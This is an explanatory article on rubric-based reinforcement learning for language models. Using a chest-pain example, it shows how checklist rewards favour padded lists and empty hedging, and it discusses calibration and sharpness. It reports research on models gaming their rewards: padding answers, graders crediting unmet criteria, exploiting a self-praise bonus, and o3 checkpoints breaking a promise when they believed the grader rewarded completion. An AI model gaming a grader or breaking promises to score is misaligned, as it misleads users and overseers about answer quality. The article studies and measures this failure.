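# Telling honest thoroughness and uncertainty apart from answers that cover everything to score points

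## How checklist rewards make long answers pay

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, by scoring its answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. In mathematics and programming, a program can easily compute the reward by comparing the final result with a known solution or running the code against tests. Nobody can check a reply to "why does my chest hurt?" that way. For such questions, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grader, usually a second language model, uses to score the answer.

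A rubric has advantages over a single overall mark, since people can read it, see where an answer lost points and change what it asks for. But a reward that counts the required items in an answer also encourages adding more items. This is hard to spot because good answers can be long too. A doctor's thinking about a set of symptoms, a fair summary of a political dispute and a frank admission of uncertainty may all set out several possibilities, so they can look much like an answer written to collect points.

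### From answer to reward

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces training on written criteria to Constitutional AI (2022), which applied one fixed set of principles to every prompt, and Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned written rules directly into rewards for safety training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the method its now familiar form, in which each prompt has its own checklist and the score on that checklist is the reward.

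Their procedure starts with a strong language model, which reads a reference answer and writes a rubric from it, about seven or eight items long on average. Each item carries a label: essential, important, optional, or "pitfall" for a common mistake. The model in training then writes 16 answers to the prompt without seeing the rubric, and the grader returns a yes or a no for every item in every answer. A formula combines the verdicts:

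$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $k$ is the number of criteria. The weight of criterion $j$ is $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the grader says yes and 0 if it says no. The result is the answer's coverage, the share of the available weight it earned, from 0 to 1. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. They also tried giving the grader the whole checklist and asking for one overall mark, which did somewhat better. Developers have since used the approach well beyond medicine and science. According to the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), a rubric grader supplied most of the reward in training a model to write long research reports.

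The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt, so the absolute score doesn't matter. If one answer gets 0.8 and the others get 0.7, the model moves toward the one that got 0.8. Because the algorithm typically rescales rewards by their spread within the group, a small gap can affect the model as much as a large one.

Changing one verdict from no to yes adds that criterion's weight, $w_j$, divided by the total weight, regardless of the rest of the answer or how hard the criterion was to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care, which can add no more than a reminder to stay hydrated, though a language model can produce the reminder with almost no effort. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases in set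 ways and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming one more checklist item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation subtracted 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test added 0.3. Paraphrasing alone moved the reward by about one point, so those last two changes are too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording. In a companion test on medical prompts, adding correct and relevant material that no criterion had asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points, presumably because a longer passage happens to satisfy some criteria.

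The formula has no term for length, repetition or irrelevance either. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) call coverage a measure of recall, which is the share of wanted items that a search returns. A search that returns every document in the library has perfect recall. Similarly, surplus content doesn't lower an answer's score unless a criterion penalizes it. When Ryu and colleagues trained a model on this reward, its answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, but a grader comparing whole answers preferred them to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

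### What the criteria ask for

An answer satisfies a presence-based criterion by containing something, such as a named condition or a warning, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim or an irrelevant item. "Lists at least three symptoms of X" is presence-based, and "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria" is absence-based. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give both examples in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from a large collection of machine-written rubrics, and found that presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. Nearly half of the total weight went to specific factual statements that the answer had to make. The imbalance was smaller, 76.1% against 22.5%, in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations for which physicians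 wrote the criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues explain this imbalance by pointing out that a rubric's author can list the facts, names and disclaimers an answer should include, but can hardly list all the ways it might be bloated, tangential, overconfident or subtly false. In earlier work, Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall items from their rubrics, and the trained model's score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that the machine-written pitfalls were too vague to catch the mistakes the model made.

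One of their published rubrics shows how this works on a real question. The prompt describes a man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents (a unit of dose). The rubric awards 5 points for giving that dose and another 17 for the formula, the arithmetic, the reason for correcting only part of the deficit, the patient's weight and blood values, and an interpretation of one of those values. A single correct sentence would therefore earn 5 of the 22 positive points. Some of the other content is useful, especially the reason for a partial dose, which could stop a reader from giving too much. Repeating the patient's measurements to the person who supplied them is harder to defend, but it earns 3 points. Even the rubric's one pitfall,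 worth minus 1, penalises failing to mention a risk, so avoiding it also means writing more.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a template for generating criteria, which warns against rubrics that a model could satisfy through keyword stuffing, excessive length or "superficial element coverage". But the template also asks for small criteria that a grader can judge one at a time, which can make superficial coverage easier to reward. A grader asked only whether an answer mentions pneumonia will say yes whether it comes first in a reasoned ranking or eleventh in a list of fourteen.

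### Honest answers that look like lists

Reward-driven coverage is unwanted content that appears in an answer because it earns points, when neither the evidence nor the user's need calls for it. The definition depends on why a sentence was included, which the text doesn't show. Three forms of honest answer are especially hard to tell apart from reward-driven coverage.

The first is the differential diagnosis, a clinician's ordered list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Breadth is part of its purpose, because a doctor who fixes on one explanation too early may miss the right one. Tests of medical skill therefore reward breadth. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026), which draws on 302 published hospital cases, gives credit when repeated attempts at a case add diagnoses that are really different from earlier ones. Diagnosis also matters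 for rubric training, since it accounts for half of the 20,166 medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues assembled.

A balanced answer to a contested question also includes several items. Someone who asks whether a minimum wage reduces employment should hear more than one view, with the main evidence for each. An honest statement of uncertainty may list several factors too. A builder who can't say when a roof will be finished may explain that it depends on the weather, the slate delivery and what turns up underneath. In all these cases, the honest writer includes several items because the evidence leaves several open. A model rewarded for coverage may include the same items because each might be on the checklist, so a reader can't tell from a sentence like "Pulmonary embolism is also possible" which reason led to it.

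### One patient, two answers

Suppose a patient reports chest pain that gets worse when they breathe in, and the evidence supports these probabilities: muscle strain 55%, pleurisy (inflammation of the lining around the lungs) 20%, pneumonia 12%, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) 6% and heart attack 2%. Nine other conditions that fit the case poorly share the remaining 5%. These figures are made up for illustration and are no guide to real chest pain.

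Answer A ranks the first four conditions, names muscle strain as the most likely cause, and explains when to seek urgent care. Answer B lists all fourteen in no particular order and gives the same urgent-care advice. A grader scores both on ten equally weighted criteria.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions muscle strain | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions pleurisy | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions pneumonia | 1 | 1 |
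| Mentions pulmonary embolism | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions heart attack | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions one of the nine other conditions | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions another of the nine | 0 | 1 |
| Gives urgent-care advice | 1 | 1 |
| Names the likeliest cause | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves out poorly fitting conditions | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **8** |

A's reward is 0.7 and B's is 0.8, so training would move the model toward B. One of the three points that A missed is arguably fair, since a doctor might well want heart attack on the list despite its 2% probability. The other two were for conditions with a probability of about half a percent each, and each counted as much as the point for muscle strain, which is roughly a hundred times as likely.

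Listing all nine extra conditions, as B does, also makes sense for a model that has no access to the rubric and so can't pick out the two that are on it. Adding one of the nine to answer A at random would lose the point for leaving out poor fits and gain a point only two times in nine, so the score would fall on average. Adding all nine would lose the same single point but always gain two. The rubric doesn't discourage ranking either. An answer that ranked all fourteen conditions, named muscle strain as the most likely and gave the urgent-care advice would score 9, more than either A or B.

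The result is partly due to a badly written rubric. If naming the most likely cause counted triple, A would win by 9 points to 8 out of 12, so the example doesn't prove that every checklist must favour the long list. But somebody would have to know in advance which item deserved the extra weight. The rubric's proportions are also plausible, since nine of the ten criteria are presence-based, close to the share that Mahmoud and colleagues measured. Turning the last criterion into a penalty would still leave A behind. If an answer lost a point for listing poor fits and the grader divided by the nine positive points, as HealthBench does, A would score 6 out of 9 and B 7 out of 9. The scores do change with the wording, and *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for legal and financial questions, includes a correction for this.

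A score of 0.8 doesn't show which eight of ten checklist points an answer met. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as one of compression, in which a reward reduces many features of a good answer to a single number. Quite different behaviours can therefore receive the same score, and strong training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

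Written scales for differential diagnoses differ in what they reward. The four-point scale in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reserves its top mark for a list with the obvious conditions plus "reasonable zebras" ("zebras" is medical slang for rare diseases). B might earn that mark if "reasonable" is read generously, but A would not. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives 4 out of 5 to an answer that lists a suitable range of diagnoses and ranks them by priority using the available evidence. A fits that description fairly well, but B's list is unranked.

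Most readers would prefer A. It gives the patient a likely cause, a short list of alternatives and guidance on when to worry, whereas much of B would apply equally to anyone with chest pain. What makes A better, and can a score reflect it?

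## What makes coverage reward-driven

There are three obvious ways to decide whether a reward shaped an answer like Answer B in the chest-pain example: look at the text, check whether quality fell while the reward rose, or ask whether the content would still be there if it earned no reward.

### Judging by the text

The simplest way to look for reward-driven coverage is to count characters, list items, or hedging words such as "may" and "possibly". Some of these counts rise under coverage rewards. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. When individual prompts were tracked through training, scores on presence-based criteria rose with length (a correlation of 0.53), while scores on absence-based criteria were unrelated to length.

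But counts alone can't establish whether a particular answer is reward-driven. Suppose another patient has had a fever for a week with no other findings, and the evidence supports fourteen conditions about equally. An unordered list of all fourteen would then be accurate, even if it had the same length and number of items and hedges as Answer B. A careful doctor and a model trained to collect points could write the same list, word for word.

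Shortening the answers doesn't solve the problem either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured appropriateness, its term for the score on physician-written HealthBench criteria that the model never trained on. These include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The untrained model scored 54.1, and training on a coverage reward lowered its score to 26.0. When the researchers halved the maximum length during training, answers were 42% shorter but scored only 27.1. They concluded that length was not the cause. A model trained on a different version of the reward wrote about 9,800 characters per answer, over three times the untrained model's length, and scored 36.8.

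### Judging by the outcome

Most research on reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, defines it by its results. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues cites a strict version, in which optimizing an imperfect reward lowers performance on the true objective. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser one. They treat a grader's score as the sum of true quality $r_{\text{true}}$, a bias term $B$ for features the grader wrongly favours, and random noise. Hacking occurs when

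$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B]>0 \quad\text{while}\quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}]\le 0$$

where $t$ is training time and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over answers. On this version, a model whose answers merely stop improving while its bias score climbs is already hacking.

Researchers can't observe true quality directly, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) approximates it with a stronger grader from a different model family, which rescores answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps. The paper counts a high training score with a large gap between the two graders as hacking. It also tracks the "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training grader passes but the stronger one rejects.

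### Grader error and rubric design

A reward can rise without the answers improving if the grader gives credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet, or if it applies the rubric correctly but the rubric omits much of what makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two causes.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, was not used in training. The weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, and the strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

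To measure grader error, the panel rescored the same answers on the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just gained credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members judged unmet. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The share also rose by about 25 percentage points when the researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with larger versions of the model, at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

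The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors, but both graders made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, the grader passed a criterion with several parts after finding only some of them. In the rest, it credited a point the answer didn't state, or accepted something on roughly the right subject in place of the specific claim. All of these errors would help an answer that touches on many subjects briefly. HealthBench scores confirmed that the weak grader's rewards had become misleading. The score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept almost all of its gain.

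To examine rubric design, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained model's final answers with the original model's twice, once using the rubric and once judging whole answers without seeing it. In the strong-grader medical run, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. Of the 432 prompts on which neither comparison ended in a tie, 304 showed this reversal. Because the same models made both judgements, a difference in their ability can't explain the reversal.

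The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points and every other score fell, with conciseness falling furthest. The judges' scale for factual correctness counted errors, so a longer answer could lose marks without being less accurate per claim. The researchers' separate count of claims suggests that this happened. As scores on presence-based criteria rose, readers met more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01).

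The strong grader reduced the drop in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even the strong-grader science run, the best of the four, beat its starting model in only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rest of the problem comes from giving presence-based criteria 90.2% of the weight. During training, the share of these criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, 35 percentage points, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The gain for criteria requiring a specific factual statement was only 12.5 points.

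The researchers say this evidence is correlational. They never trained a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the damage disappeared, and they had enough compute for only one run of each kind. One of their supporting comparisons is also weak. On HealthBench prompts the overall rating fell by 0.24, and they link the smaller effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the model hadn't trained on those rubrics, so the rubrics can't have shaped its answers.

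*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes the explanation with an experiment that kept every criterion's wording but changed aggregation, the rule that turns verdicts into a reward. The researchers put the criteria into groups and gave reward for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9, so aggregation is a cause of the damage, at least on medical questions. But the untrained model scored 54.1, so about two thirds of the loss remained, and Mahmoud and colleagues' account of missing criteria may explain some of it.

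An outcome test has two drawbacks as a definition. Its result depends on who measures quality, and competent judges can reach opposite conclusions. When the same researchers trained a model on science questions, one rubric-free judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and another preferred it in 90.3%. The training was a success by the first judge's verdicts and a clear case of hacking by the second's. Whether such judges deserve trust is a separate problem. An outcome test also applies to a whole answer or training run, so it can't identify the sentences at fault. An answer may get worse overall but gain a useful warning about a blood clot, or improve overall but list three conditions only to score points.

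### Judging by the cause

The remaining definition is counterfactual. An item is reward-driven if the model would have left it out had it earned no reward. This test applies to individual items and doesn't require judging the whole answer. It also works for items that have two causes. If the evidence alone would have led the model to mention pulmonary embolism, the mention isn't reward-driven, even if it also earned points.

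An item can depend on the reward without being padding. A terse model might leave out an important warning until training rewards it, even though the patient needs that warning. An experiment therefore has to check both whether an item depends on the reward and whether the case requires it.

### Change the evidence

Suppose a scan rules out pulmonary embolism in the patient with chest pain. A list of diagnoses based on the evidence should then drop it, while a list learned as a response to the words "chest pain" may still include it.

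Several research groups have built pairs of cases for this kind of test. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. In each pair, the second case keeps most of the first patient's story but replaces the findings that decide between two diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes. It mainly measures how often a model that diagnosed the first case correctly gives the same diagnosis for the second. Among the 17 systems tested, leading models diagnosed the original cases accurately but often failed to change their answer. GPT-5 ignored the decisive finding altogether in more than 35% of its errors. *MamaBench* (2026) applies the same idea to maternal and child health, using pairs written by experts, and calls the failure "diagnostic fixation".

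A good test also needs changes that shouldn't affect the answer, because a list that changes whenever the prompt does is no more tied to the evidence than one that never changes. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), plausible but irrelevant additions changed Gemini's diagnosis in 40% of the altered cases and ChatGPT's in 30%.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, show how to separate these influences. They asked a model for the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, then changed only the patient's breathing measurements. Worsening measurements raised the estimate by 16, 31 or 45 percentage points, depending on the size of the change, while neutral additions did not change it. In another experiment, they changed only the earlier risk estimate that the model saw. Raising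 that figure from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points, so the model's answer depended partly on something other than the evidence. The model also responded less to strong improvement than to equally strong deterioration, so a test of lists should check whether the model removes conditions as readily as it adds them.

None of these experiments measured the length of a list or compared a model before and after rubric training. A model can also ignore new evidence for reasons unrelated to reward, such as patterns learned from ordinary medical text. To show that the reward was the cause, an experimenter would have to show that the model's list changed with the evidence before rubric training but no longer did afterward.

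### Change the grader

The most direct test is to train the same model twice, once with a reward for the content in question and once without. Wang, Hao and colleagues did this for several artificial features. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an ordinary rubric grader and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second grader detected a chosen feature, such as praise for the answer within the answer. Because they had added the bonus themselves, they could track its effect separately from that of the ordinary reward.

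In six of the eight settings, the feature spread while the ordinary reward fell or stopped rising. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the other two settings, no hacking appeared, possibly because the model so rarely produced the rewarded feature that training had little to reinforce. Rewarding a feature therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to produce it. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and it began earlier when the feature tended to occur in answers that were already good. This suggests that models may learn to exploit lists early, since an answer that names more conditions is often better early in training.

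Ryu and colleagues came closer to testing coverage itself. Using the same base model and source of prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues, they compared the standard reward with one that also counts the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. The new reward produced answers that were 2.6 times shorter but satisfied a similar share of the rubric. On HealthBench, a judge working without the rubric preferred the model trained with the new reward to the original model 74.1% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the model trained with the standard reward. Much of the text in the longer answers evidently did little to raise the rubric score or help the reader.

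The new reward penalizes surplus sentences, though, so it doesn't quite match the counterfactual in the definition, where they earn nothing. The penalty could also make the model omit honest content, particularly since the rubric determines which sentences count as necessary. A cleaner experiment would delete one criterion, such as "mentions pulmonary embolism", retrain the model, and count how often it still mentions the condition in cases that suggest it and in cases that don't.

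An alternative that takes fewer resources is to change what a trained model believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. For a late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, against 9% for the other copy. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

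The documents had to describe a grader whose preference conflicted with someone else's. Otherwise, a model might reasonably infer that users shared the grader's preference and change its behaviour to help them. The same design would work for differential diagnoses. One copy of the model would read that graders reward long lists while patients want short ones, and the other would read the opposite. Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty, so this experiment remains to be done.

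### Ask for one answer

The experimenter can also ask the model for its single best diagnosis and then, in a fresh conversation, for a list. The difference in length is irrelevant because the requests themselves cause it. If the best diagnosis comes first in the list, and the order holds when the experimenter repeats the request, the list probably reflects a ranking. If the model reliably picks muscle strain when it has to choose, but puts it ninth of fourteen when it doesn't, the model can make a judgement that its list doesn't show.

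Some rewards give a model no reason to show which answer it thinks is best. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to produce a set of different answers and rewards them for how many are correct. When only one answer is correct, the reward depends only on whether the set includes it, so it earns the same in last place as in first. A model trained this way might know which of its answers is best without having learned to put it first.

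This comparison would be easy to run, but no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run it on the same model before and after rubric training. Direct tests of the causal definition are generally scarce. The evidence tests mostly look at single diagnoses, and the tests that change the grader mostly look at features other than lists. The experiment by Ryu and colleagues comes closest to testing surplus coverage.

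### Selection without a motive

Saying that a language model included a sentence "because" the sentence earned points need not imply that the model wants points. A cactus has spines because spiny plants were eaten less and left more offspring, though the cactus intends nothing. Training selects among a model's habits in a similar way.

The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how patterns of computation inside a model gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads training to reinforce them. It refers to motivations only to predict what a model will do, and does not claim that anything inside the model resembles a human motive.

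Højmark and colleagues study the narrower concept of reward-seeking, which a model shows only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can consistently earn high rewards without any such representation. For example, it might list fourteen conditions out of habit, and the list would stay the same however many invented documents about graders it read. That result would show that the model wasn't reward-seeking, but reward could still have produced the habit, and only a comparison between training runs could show whether it did.

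Selection also changes how often a model says something, so it may be impossible to tell which particular sentence the reward caused. Suppose a model rewarded in training for naming pulmonary embolism does so in 90% of its answers to a certain kind of case, and an otherwise identical model trained without that reward does so in 30%. If the reward never causes an omission, it accounts for 60 of every 90 mentions, or two thirds. The experimenter can't identify which 60, but has measured how much the reward increases mentions of pulmonary embolism.

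### When the answer is good anyway

If an answer is accurate, well ordered and useful, its origin often doesn't matter to the person reading it. A patient with a clot benefits from the warning whether it came from careful reasoning or from a checklist. Coverage rewards can also improve answers. In the writing experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges working without a rubric preferred the trained model's work almost every time.

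The reason a model mentions something matters more for predicting its next answer than for judging the current one. Højmark and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Its correct results gave little reason to trust it at a new hospital. Similarly, a model that mentions clots because doing so earns points may be right about one patient, then give the same warning to another whose scan has ruled them out.

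The cause also affects what a reader can learn from a single good answer. Suppose one model mentions pulmonary embolism in 90% of chest-pain cases, whether or not the patient has a clot. Its warning may be correct, but it gives the patient no more reason to worry than before. Suppose another model mentions it for 80% of patients who have a clot and 10% of those who don't. The same warning from this model should make a reader multiply their estimated odds of a clot by eight.

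## Calibrated uncertainty and empty hedging

A weather forecast can be as uninformative as a warning given to every patient. Someone who predicts the average weather every day will be right on average, but the predictions won't help anyone plan for a particular day. Forecasters therefore judge forecasts by both calibration and sharpness.

*Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a method as calibrated if events with a stated probability of p happen with frequency p. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain. Sharpness is how much a forecast narrows the range of possible outcomes, so "18 to 20 degrees" is sharper than "10 to 28 degrees". Anyone can judge sharpness from the forecasts alone, but judging calibration also requires knowing what happened. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting,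 Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration", which means being as specific as possible while keeping the stated probabilities in line with how often events happen.

A simulation shows why calibration isn't enough. One forecaster sees the current state of the atmosphere and makes the best possible forecast from it. Another ignores the current state and always gives the long-run average, with a spread wide enough to cover all conditions. After 10,000 forecasts, both passed a standard check of calibration, and so did two more forecasters with built-in errors.

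### A hundred patients

Suppose that 30 of 100 patients have an illness, and doctors estimate each patient's risk. Anna gives everyone a 30% chance. Ben gives 30 patients a 90% chance, and 27 of them turn out to be ill. He gives the other 70 about a 4% chance, and 3 of them are ill. Anna and Ben are both calibrated, but only Ben's estimates would help anyone decide whom to treat.

The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

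$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(y_t-p_t)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients, $p_t$ is the stated probability for patient $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if that patient is ill and 0 if not. A lower score is better. Anna is off by 0.7 for each of the 30 ill patients and by 0.3 for each of the 70 healthy ones, so she scores 0.21. Ben scores about 0.056.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, slightly adapted, the split is:

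$$B=\underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The sums run over the different probabilities a forecaster uses. $P_k$ is one of those probabilities, $n_k$ is the number of patients who received it, $\bar y_k$ is the share of them who were ill, and $\bar y$ is the share of all patients who were ill. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, zero is the best value. Resolution measures how much the share of ill patients in each group differs from the overall share. Uncertainty depends only on how common the illness is, and here it is 0.21 for every forecaster.

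Two more doctors show that the parts can vary separately. Carla uses Ben's groups but rounds his estimates to 100% and 0%. Dan also uses only 100% and 0%, but he picks his 30 patients at random, and 9 of them are ill.

| Doctor | Estimates | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 90% for 30 patients, about 4% for 70 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.056 |
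| Carla | 100% for Ben's 30 patients, 0% for the rest | 0.004 | 0.154 | 0.060 |
| Dan | 100% for 30 random patients, 0% for the rest | 0.210 | 0 | 0.420 |

Dan is as sharp as Carla, but his score is by far the worst. Sharpness is a virtue only in a calibrated forecaster, which is why the principle also requires calibration. According to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020), the sharpest of the calibrated forecasters also has the best score.

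Carla is overconfident but nearly as good as Ben, and her fault is easy to fix. Someone who kept a record of her forecasts could read her "100%" as 90% and her "0%" as 4% to get Ben's estimates. As Zhu and Ebert explain, statistical correction can always repair reliability, but it can't improve resolution. It can't repair Anna's forecasts because they don't distinguish between patients.

### The same gap in language models

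Researchers can ask a model for a confidence score with each answer, or estimate one from the probabilities it assigns to its words. Such scores can have Anna's fault. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone find the wrong answers.

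A common measure of that ability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, models answering realistic factual questions mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85.

The paper simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. If the model's AUROC is 0.71 and it withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong, it must also withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still withholds about 28% of them, and the share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Few developers would accept a model that refuses so often. The paper proposes that the model give its doubtful answers anyway and make clear that they are doubtful.

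Hedges can help show which answers are doubtful. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions and compared three signals: the probabilities of the model's words, a number the model gave for its own uncertainty, and the hedges in its answer as another model interpreted them. The hedges were generally the best signal, both for calibration and for separating right answers from wrong ones, though good calibration didn't guarantee good separation.

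In one result, some small models seemed good at separating right answers from wrong ones because the judging model rated answers that ignored the instructions as highly uncertain. Those answers were often wrong, so the scores looked informative even when the small model had expressed no doubt.

### Three kinds of hedge

Hedges differ in whether they change with the case and in how much they tell the reader. A doctor might tell a patient whose chest hurts when breathing in, "This is probably a muscle strain, because the spot is tender when I press it." If the spot weren't tender, the doctor would say "possibly" or name something else. The word "probably" therefore reflects the doctor's confidence, and the answer includes a reason the patient can check.

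A blanket hedge is one attached to every answer. A model that always begins with "I may be mistaken" is never wrong to say so, but a reader learns nothing from it about any particular answer. Anna's 30% was also a blanket hedge, even though it was numerically exact.

Other hedges are empty from the start. They don't vary with the evidence and give the reader no idea of likelihood. "Many factors can contribute to chest pain" gives neither a probability nor a reason. "It could be a heart attack" is little better, because "could" applies equally to a 2% chance and a 55% chance. Answer B in the earlier chest-pain example amounts to a list of fourteen empty hedges.

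A hedge can be useful without a number. Yona, Geva and Matias contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". The reader can respond to the first by clarifying the question and to the second by looking the fact up. "I'm not certain" would be true in both situations, but the reader wouldn't know which to do.

Even when a hedge tracks confidence, readers can infer that confidence only roughly. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected hedged answers in seven languages and asked about ten native speakers of each language to mark the lowest and highest confidence that each answer suggested. In English, the range averaged 39% to 61%, and in every language the average width was between 22 and 29 percentage points. Speakers of different languages also interpreted hedges of similar strength differently.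 For example, Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest statements than English speakers did.

Models also have trouble putting a probability into words, even when they are given the number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), nine models received simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. For each prediction, they chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven others for how certain the prediction was. The models usually chose the same phrases when they saw the same prediction again, but their phrases often ranked predictions in a different order from the underlying numbers, especially for certainty. Giving them exact summary figures didn't solve the problem, which suggests that part of the difficulty is choosing the words.

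The researchers had to keep their scoring from rewarding blanket hedging. A model that described every event as "likely" would never put two events in the wrong order, so they took points off models that didn't use all the phrases.

### Matching words to confidence

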